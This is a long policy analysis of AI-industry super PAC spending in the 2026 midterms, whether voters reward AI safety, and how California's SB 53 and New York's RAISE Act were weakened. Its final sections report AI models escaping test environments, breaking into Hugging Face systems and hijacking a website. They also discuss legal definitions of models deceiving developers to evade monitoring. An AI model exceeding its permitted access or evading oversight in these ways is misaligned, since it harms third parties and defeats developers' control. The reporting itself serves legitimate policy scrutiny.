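Two other candidates who had written state AI laws won with Public First's help. Scott Wiener won a House seat in California after the network transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who helped write the AI act that the state later replaced, beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* notes that a crypto billionaire's committee also supported Rutinel. Both men had other advantages. Wiener had represented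 San Francisco in the state Senate for almost a decade, and Rutinel was a Democrat challenging a Republican in a very good year for Democrats.

Leading the Future's most expensive effort in a competitive general election failed. American Mission, its Republican arm, and a closely linked super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. NDTV Profit gives "more than $4.1 million", which may reflect an earlier cut-off, and the figure of over $2 million in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* covers American Mission alone. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", but The Straits Times' *US midterms* also points to the cost of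 living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party.

Leading the Future's overall record looks much better, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected and two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. But the network put much of its general-election money into safe seats. To measure its influence, one would have to subtract the number of candidates who would have won without its help. Suppose that 40 of the 48 were strong favourites with a 95% chance each, and that the other eight had even odds. The expected number of wins with no AI money at all would be

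40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.

These odds are invented, but they show that a network could win 41 of 48 races without changing any result. Fairshake's actual record has the same problem. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Public First's 10 wins from 17 don't show how much its spending achieved either. A lower win rate could mean that it took on harder races, where money is more likely to matter. The Democrats' heavy wins in November also helped its record, because about three-quarters of its spending by July had gone to support Democrats. Leading the Future had by then spent more on supporting Republicans than Democrats.

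Primaries are a better place to look for an effect of the spending. By about July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, and every candidate Public First supported except Bores had won. But both networks could see the polls before choosing whom to back, so these results may partly reflect their choice of likely winners.

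### Buying access

Spending on a candidate who is certain to win makes more sense if the aim is access to them after the election. The best evidence that donors get such access is Kalla and Broockman's experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend was a constituent who had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices about the donations. It told the others only that the visitors were constituents.

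Of the offices that didn't know about the donations, 2.4% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% of the offices that knew. The figures rise to 5.5% and 18.8% if legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff also count. Because the group assigned the wording at random, differences between the offices are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The counts are small, though, since the 12.5% is eight offices out of 64. The experiment also didn't measure what legislators did after the meetings.

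Studies find that campaign money has less effect on what legislators do once in office. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Party, ideology and constituents' preferences explained votes much better than contributions did.

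Money might still affect what legislators do before a vote. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) examined three bills in House committees and found that contributions predicted how hard members worked on a bill but did little to predict their votes. Influence at that stage would help companies that want to weaken or delay a safety bill, since a committee can do either without a recorded floor vote.

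The two AI networks' spending differs somewhat from the donations in these studies because super PACs can't give to candidates, but a legislator will still notice $500,000 of supportive advertising. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, who said after the election that federal legislation should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". He may well have held this view already, which would explain why the network supported him.

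Two other candidates supported by Leading the Future have been less helpful to it. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he ended up favouring state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

Public First may have an influential ally in Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission. It spent more than $1.6 million helping her win a close primary in North Carolina in March. Public First would have welcomed the commission's rejection of Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill in June, but so many other groups opposed the draft that the commission might have rejected it without that spending.

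### Deterring legislators

A super PAC could also influence legislators without spending anything on their races. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argue that an interest group can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent unless the legislator cooperates. If the legislator gives in, the group keeps its money and no payment appears in the records. A super PAC that spends modestly could therefore have much more influence than its filings suggest.

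People who campaign for AI regulation say this is happening. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg early in 2026 that legislators in both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model", meaning the one Fairshake used. His group wants the public to worry about industry money, so his statement isn't enough to establish the claim, but he deals with congressional offices and is in a position to know.

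Bores's defeat was an obvious warning to other sponsors of AI safety bills. By July, Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against him, and nothing opposing Republicans. After the election it had enough money left for two more campaigns of that size. If a safety bill has 50 co-sponsors, each has little to fear from two campaigns, but the lead sponsor is a much likelier target. James Q. Wilson's account of regulation suggests that a bill of this kind depends on a determined lead sponsor.

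Still, politicians showed little sign of fear in what they did next. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favoured AI safety rules as "far from silenced" by the June primaries. In July, Illinois passed the strictest of the three state frontier laws, even though Meta had a committee there. Dozens of members of Congress promoted AI regulation in September, when Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, argued after the election that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money.

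The attack on Bores also mobilised people who wanted regulation and lost the attackers some financial support. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't donate again. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a tech industry group, thought supporters of regulation were making excuses for a loss. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in an article reposted by Encode AI. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

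None of this rules out deterrence, because legislators who dropped a bill quietly would not have appeared in the September headlines. Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing legislators who are retiring with similar colleagues who are running again, since a super PAC can't threaten someone who is leaving politics. If the threat works, then after Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, support for safety bills should have fallen among those running relative to those retiring, with the largest drop where a primary challenge was most plausible. Researchers would need to count bills sponsored and amendments offered as well as votes, because a frightened legislator can avoid the subject before it reaches a vote. They would also need to account for the change in public opinion over the same months, which could have pushed legislators towards regulation and hidden the effect of the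 threat.

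## Whether voters reward AI safety

Alex Jacquez believes that politicians fear voters, and many governance proposals are based on the same belief. They leave decisions to elected officials or their appointees, on the assumption that voters will punish neglect of safety at the next election.

For voters to reward AI safety, they must care about it enough that it outweighs their other reasons for choosing a candidate. They must also know which official is responsible and give that official some credit for disasters that didn't happen. Finally, the official must still face an election they could lose.

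### What voters think about AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want the government to regulate it. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a report by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of respondents thought the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That question combined two subjects, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of data security.

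At the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Voters may have had many harms in mind, including unemployment. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. So voters care about AI, but often about dangers other than those that frontier safety laws address.

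### How much AI counts in the vote

An opinion can be very popular and still have little effect on elections. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, but a bill requiring them failed in the Senate. Few supporters would have voted against a senator over it, but many opponents would have. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue affects a person's vote.

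Polls from the autumn of 2026 give quite different impressions of how important AI was to voters, mostly because the questions differed. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how registered voters rated 16 issues one at a time. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covers an AP-NORC survey about priorities for the next Congress. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, gives the results of a Pew question that voters answered in their own words. The exit-poll figure for AI comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation, and the comparison with other issues comes from CBS News (2026).

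| Poll | Question, in substance | AI | Top issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, rated list | Is this very important to your vote? | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC | Should this be a high priority for Congress? | About 40%, for new AI laws | The cost of living, about 80% |
| Exit poll | Was this "crucial" or "a major factor" in your vote? | 56%, for AI and data centres | Corruption and the cost of living, about 90% each |
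| Pew, open question | What do you most want candidates to talk about? | 9% at most | Economic issues, 29% |

Supporters of regulation like to quote the 56% figure, and Lau and colleagues read the exit poll as close to a mandate to act on AI. But voters could call as many issues as they liked a major factor, and far more of them chose corruption and the cost of living. On Pew's list, AI came eleventh, just below gun policy. AI's weakest result was on the open question, where government ethics came second with 9%, so AI can't have done better than that. However, open questions probably understate newer issues, which people may care about without thinking of them first.

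The figures from the broadcasters and the AP also aren't independent of one another. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) explains that a single firm, SSRS, surveyed about 80,000 voters for the AP, CBS, NBC, CNN and others. Several headlines about AI and the election may therefore come from the same interviews.

A better test of salience is how people vote when their opinion on an issue conflicts with their party's. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in the exit poll opposed having a data centre built in their community, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue wasn't important enough for them to switch parties.

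*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) is more optimistic about the issue's effect. It reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race, against 25% for the Republican. The relationship remained after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who had already turned against Donald Trump might also have adopted the Democrats' position on data centres, which would produce the same relationship without the issue changing any votes. A small effect could still have decided some close races, but a survey of this size would be unlikely to detect it.

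Politicians respond to what they expect voters to do, and in the spring they did not expect AI to matter much to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation. The Hugging Face hack and the election have probably raised the figure for AI.

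AI also matters more to Democratic voters than to Republicans. Pew Research Center found that 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates called it very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. Leading the Future pointed out after the election that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even if all 56 Democrats voted for one, it would need at least four Republicans, whose voters are less likely to reward them for supporting it.

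### AI safety or data centres

Even the 56% may have little to do with AI safety. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes the exit-poll item as "AI and data centers", while CBS News and the AP refer to "AI data centers". If the second wording is closer to what voters saw, most of them were probably thinking about the data centers themselves.

People oppose data centres largely for local reasons, such as water, noise and bills. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo published, 65% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, and the researchers asked them to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of responses, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. One of these respondents wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to the purpose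 of a frontier safety law.

Local construction can move votes. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied wind turbines in Ontario, where the provincial government had taken planning decisions away from local communities. The governing party lost between 4 and 10 percentage points in precincts with an existing or proposed turbine, but the people who benefited from cleaner electricity hardly noticed.

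Opposition to data centres seems to work in much the same way. Voters approved limits on them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in 2026, including a ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building one nearby, and only 8% liked them for it. A politician can respond by voting against a building permit or promising lower electricity bills, but neither would require OpenAI to report an accident or have its models audited.

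CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres, so votes against data centres may partly reflect opposition to AI itself. Some successful candidates did talk about catastrophe. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused tech billionaires of building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. He won decisively, but that doesn't mean this message won him votes. Pollsters could learn much more by asking separately about electricity prices, jobs and catastrophic accidents, and which of these would make voters abandon their usual party.

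### Knowing whom to blame

Voters can punish a party for inflation when they think they know who is responsible. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, report that about two-thirds of voters believed Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and that about 8 in 10 of those voters backed the Democrat in their House race. By contrast, voters were split over which party would do a better job on AI, according to Boston 25 News.

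Even people who follow AI safety have trouble assigning responsibility for it. After the Hugging Face hack, a voter could have blamed Congress for never passing a law, Trump for resisting one, Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, or California legislators for making SB 53's reporting duty so narrow. Each of them could have blamed OpenAI, which ran the test. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while a Republican is president, which will make it easier for each party to blame the other for inaction.

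In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), the political scientists G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in 19 democracies and found that voters judged governments on the economy more consistently where one party clearly controlled policy. Voters in the European Union are even further removed from AI enforcement than those in the United States. They elect the Parliament, and their national governments nominate commissioners, but nobody can vote against the AI Office officials who decide whether to open a case.

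Voters who are unsure whom to blame tend to rely on party loyalty. Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested this in *Attributing Blame* (2008), an experiment about Hurricane Katrina. They asked people to rank seven officials by blame for the damage, and randomly varied whether people saw each official's party, job title or both. Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party. Job titles reduced this effect, which suggests that a safety law naming one responsible official would make accountability somewhat easier.

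### Credit for prevention

Suppose that an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that a four-year term passes without one is

0.99^4 ≈ 0.961.

A governor signs a law that halves the risk, so that the chance of a quiet term becomes

0.995^4 ≈ 0.980.

The law works very well, but voters can hardly see the difference between 96.1% and 98.0%. A researcher would need roughly 1,200 terms with the law and another 1,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

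The governor's incentive is weak too. Even if voters always removed whoever was in office during a disaster, and nobody else, the law would raise her chance of re-election by less than two percentage points. She might easily lose more than that by annoying a large employer or attracting a hostile super PAC.

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from natural disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, to see whether the president's party gained votes in counties that received more money, after accounting for disaster damage.

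Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, especially payments to individuals, but found no detectable reward for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent around $3 billion a year on relief and only about $195 million a year on preparedness.

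The $15 estimate is uncertain, since a 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council for the Federal Emergency Management Agency put the saving at about $4. At either figure, preparedness appears to save much more than it costs. A more serious problem is that preparedness spending was so small that a modest reward from voters might not have shown up in the data. The government also chose where to spend the money, perhaps partly for electoral reasons, so this was not an experiment.

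Later studies found voters more discerning, though mostly in judging how politicians respond to disasters. *Make It Rain?* (John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, 2011) examined county election results from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but they reacted more strongly to the officials' response. Presidents lost support when they refused a governor's request for a disaster declaration.

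Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last for several years. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the German government's response to the Elbe floods of August 2002. The governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in flooded areas in that September's election. About a quarter of this gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009. No comparable study has shown voters rewarding a government for preventing a flood.

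Voters might have a good reason for this. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a mathematical model to show that rational voters may distrust spending on prevention when they can't tell whether it is necessary. A corrupt official could invent a danger so he can pay his friends to prevent it. Relief is easier to justify because everyone can see the damage. AI safety rules involve less public money than levees, but opponents already accuse companies of exaggerating the danger to burden their competitors, and most voters can't check whether the accusation is true.

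### Blind or rational voters

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are much more pessimistic about voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that people often vote by "blind retrospection", punishing a government for bad times whether or not it could have done anything about them. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November. They found similar effects for droughts and floods.

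The shark result has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks across the United States from 1872 to 2012 and found little sign that they reduced presidents' votes. The New Jersey estimate also shifted considerably with small changes to the analysis. Achen and Bartels have defended it, and their broader argument doesn't depend on the shark result alone.

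*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg, 2018) raises a different objection, accepting that disasters lose politicians votes but denying that this makes voters irrational. A mayor doesn't cause a hurricane, but voters can learn from the damage whether she maintained the levees. In calm weather, good and bad mayors look much the same. If voters slightly favour the mayor to begin with, they will re-elect her unless they learn something bad, so a hurricane can only hurt her chances, even though they are judging her fairly.

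The example of the AI law shows how much more informative a disaster is than its absence. Suppose that a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the governor's law halves the risk and a 50% chance that it does nothing. After a quiet term, she should believe that the law works with probability

0.980 ÷ (0.980 + 0.961) ≈ 0.505,

which is almost exactly where she started. After a term with a disaster, the probability should fall to

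0.0199 ÷ (0.0199 + 0.0394) ≈ 0.34.

So a perfectly rational voter would barely reward the governor for four safe years. The voter would learn more from an investigation that showed whether developers had followed the law.

This disagreement affects how much regulation can achieve. If Achen and Bartels are right, a governor who took every reasonable precaution would lose votes after an AI disaster, just like one who took none. If Ashworth and his co-authors are right, the careful governor could partly protect herself by showing what she had done, so she has a stronger reason to take precautions. On both accounts, voters reward prevention very little as long as nothing goes wrong.

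### Elections that come too early

An official's decisions can create risks that last far longer than a term. If a weak law leaves a 1% yearly risk of disaster in place for 20 years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18% over the whole period but only 3.9% in the first four years. Nearly four-fifths of the risk therefore falls on whoever holds office after those four years.

The new state laws have the same problem on a smaller scale. Voters in New York and Illinois couldn't judge how well their states' laws work before electing a governor, because New York voted two months before the RAISE Act takes effect and Illinois voted more than a year before its first audits. In California, Newsom can't run for governor again, however well the state's law works.

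Voters also tend to forget what happened early in a term. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found in *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014) that people want to judge presidents on the economy over all four years but mostly judge them on the final year, partly because that is the figure most readily available. An AI accident in an election year would probably matter more than a worse one three years earlier. The Hugging Face hack came less than four months before the midterms, so it had an unusually good chance of affecting the vote.

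### What incidents change

Incidents can make people notice a risk they had ignored. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such incidents "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, that mainly affect one place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

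The Hugging Face hack fits this definition only partly. It was sudden and suggested that something worse could happen, but the damage was invisible to most people and had no particular location. OpenAI's role also came out later than the intrusion itself, so people didn't learn what had happened all at once. A power cut at a hospital would have been much easier to understand.

Birkland also found that events have more influence when an organised group is ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy between disasters, while hurricane policy mostly lacked such a group. AI safety has researchers, advocacy organisations and a wealthy super PAC network, so it is better prepared than many causes were when their events occurred.

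American officials did a good deal in the months after July 2026, but little of it created new duties for companies.

| When | What officials did | Direct effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| September | Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into the hack | Possible demands for evidence |
| September | Dozens of lawmakers promoted AI proposals, and Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a select committee | None without further votes |
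| November | California's attorney general sued OpenAI | A possible court order or payment |
| November | House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None |
| November | Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to strengthen its safety duties | More incident reporting and some audits, if it passes |

The caucus has more than two dozen House members, who plan to help write AI bills and look into the causes of future incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Its members could bring expertise, but a caucus can't compel a company to do anything. The European Commission gained new powers soon after the hack only because the AI Act had set the date two years earlier. Congress had passed nothing in response by early December, but that isn't strong evidence of failure, since the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months.

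Supporters of regulation can take some encouragement from the fact that the public and politicians began paying attention to AI safety before AI had caused anything like a mass-casualty disaster. An alarming near miss can be enough to produce regulation, particularly where an agency with legal powers already exists. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with stricter rules on operator training and emergency planning.

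Public attention rarely lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem exists for years while only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which enthusiastically expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines, and another problem takes its place.

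Gallup (2022) measured such a decline after the May 2022 elementary school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. In June, 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, as many as said so of the economy. By October, the figure had fallen by 17 percentage points. Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, which may have satisfied some people, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop. Still, a stronger law would have been harder to pass in October than in June.

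Downs thought that laws and agencies created at the peak of public attention often survive after it fades, and that the agencies then give the problem more steady attention than it had before. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, when concern about pollution was near its height, and the agency kept working after the public lost interest. A short period of public alarm may therefore be enough for AI safety if legislators use it to set up an enforcement office with its own staff and budget, but it is much less helpful if they use it for hearings instead.

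The reaction can also fail to address the risk. An escape during a hacking test may lead to rules about test environments that do nothing about models that help someone make a biological weapon. A campaign against data centres may end with the same computers running in another state. Voters and politicians respond to harm they can see, and AI could cause new kinds of harm.

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, was one of the few officials to win public credit for preventing harm. She refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, and President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. It helped that Americans could see what had happened in countries where the drug was sold. A worldwide AI disaster would not allow such a comparison, because no country would be spared.

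Congress also passed a drug law that year requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its danger. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a drug bill for reasons largely unrelated to birth defects, and it was stalling before the scandal broke. Much of it then passed because he had a text ready. Trahan's rewritten bill could pass in the same way after another AI incident, but its effect would depend on its wording at that point.

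## How bargaining over the text weakens enforcement

Officials can enforce only the duties a law contains. When a sponsor drops an audit requirement or narrows a definition to win votes, the change limits what an attorney general can do about a breach years later. Scott Wiener's two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, show this most clearly.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) differ on almost every point that matters to an enforcer. Both citations are to unofficial copies in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

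| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | The ability to promptly stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
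| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, but only for harm or an imminent threat to public safety | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| Liability and other remedies | Injunctions, damages and punitive damages | None listed, except in whistleblower cases |
| Who may sue | The attorney general, and employees who suffer retaliation | The same |

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The developer's safety plan would have been only part of the evidence, and the court could have compared it with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. The plan would also have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

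SB 53 instead requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models. It sets no minimum standard for any of them. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but will have few grounds to do so if the framework is weak or vague. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points.

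SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because it penalises a missing report or a misleading statement even if nobody gets hurt. SB 1047's large penalties required harm or an imminent threat, and for a paperwork breach the attorney general would mainly have had to seek a court order. That version of SB 1047 was already a compromise, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a newsletter's reading of the bill, attributes many of the last amendments to Anthropic.

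SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to "large" ones, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

### The last weeks of negotiation

SB 53 was stronger in its earlier drafts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm.

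The analysis gives the purpose of the changes but doesn't identify who asked for each one. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the bill was weakened on 29 August and again on 5 September, after talks involving the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. On 17 September, Wiener told the outlet that he couldn't recall many of the details. The outlet does link bargaining with industry to the amendments that restricted whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles. Nobody has publicly established which participant wanted the narrower definition of an incident.

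### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act lost similar provisions at a later stage. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included some near misses, such as a model acting in ways no user had requested, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

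The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul obtained removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline, but the definitions now largely follow SB 53, so a near miss is much less likely to count as a reportable incident.

In exchange, New York's Department of Financial Services got rule-making power. It could use that power to require more informative safety frameworks, but it can't restore a ban that the legislature has removed.

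### Why the Hugging Face hack triggered no duty to report

California's definition of a critical safety incident had its first serious test with the Hugging Face hack. State officials said that the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them are easy to rule out:

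1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face intruders reached datasets and credentials belonging to another company, and nobody was hurt.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed causes, so the hack was the right kind of event. It was far too small.
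3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but again nobody was hurt.

The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

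KQED reads this as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. KQED itself says that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the building. The exclusion wouldn't protect OpenAI if a court read it this way.

OpenAI would still have two good arguments. Exploiting an unknown flaw in software, as its models did to reach the internet, isn't obviously deception. A break-in to find test answers also may not have materially raised the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's conclusion is therefore probably right, but it would be more certain if the law required injury in every case.

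SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested and a critical failure of technical controls, with no exception for evaluations. However, the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something comparably grave.

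An earlier report would have changed little in this case. OpenAI announced its responsibility within days of the attack, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. An incident from May 2026 is a better example of what can stay hidden because of the gap. Autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only in September, from Reuters, according to Mission Local, which published Pho's article. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems that became public over the summer.

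Despite the gap in the reporting duty, OpenAI may still have violated another part of SB 53. The law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which must address the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's tests broke its published commitments, the attorney general could seek a penalty, although his November lawsuit relied on older laws.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

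On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request, posted on LinkedIn. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

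This would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but not necessarily much else. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the hack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The escape may not have threatened anyone's confidential information. The request also concerned monitoring, so unless legislators changed the definition of a critical safety incident as well, a company could detect a break-in by its own model and still have no duty to tell the state.

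Accounts differ on how far OpenAI, which had openly opposed SB 1047, had changed its mind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against SB 53 too, while Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom never named the bill. The letter argued for aligning state rules with federal and international ones. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, this would have let companies ignore California's rules if they met looser federal or international guidelines. SB 53 as enacted contains a much narrower version of this idea, under which the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard, but only one at least roughly as strict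 as California's.

Critics offered several explanations for the request. Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it could create a "moat" around established developers, a common complaint about AI regulation. OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter, when it was asking for fewer state rules. But Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, though his own industry would benefit from them.

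SB 53's revenue threshold would limit that effect if it also applied to the new duty. A simpler commercial motive is that a law would make OpenAI's competitors pay for such safeguards too. OpenAI was already paying for them and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

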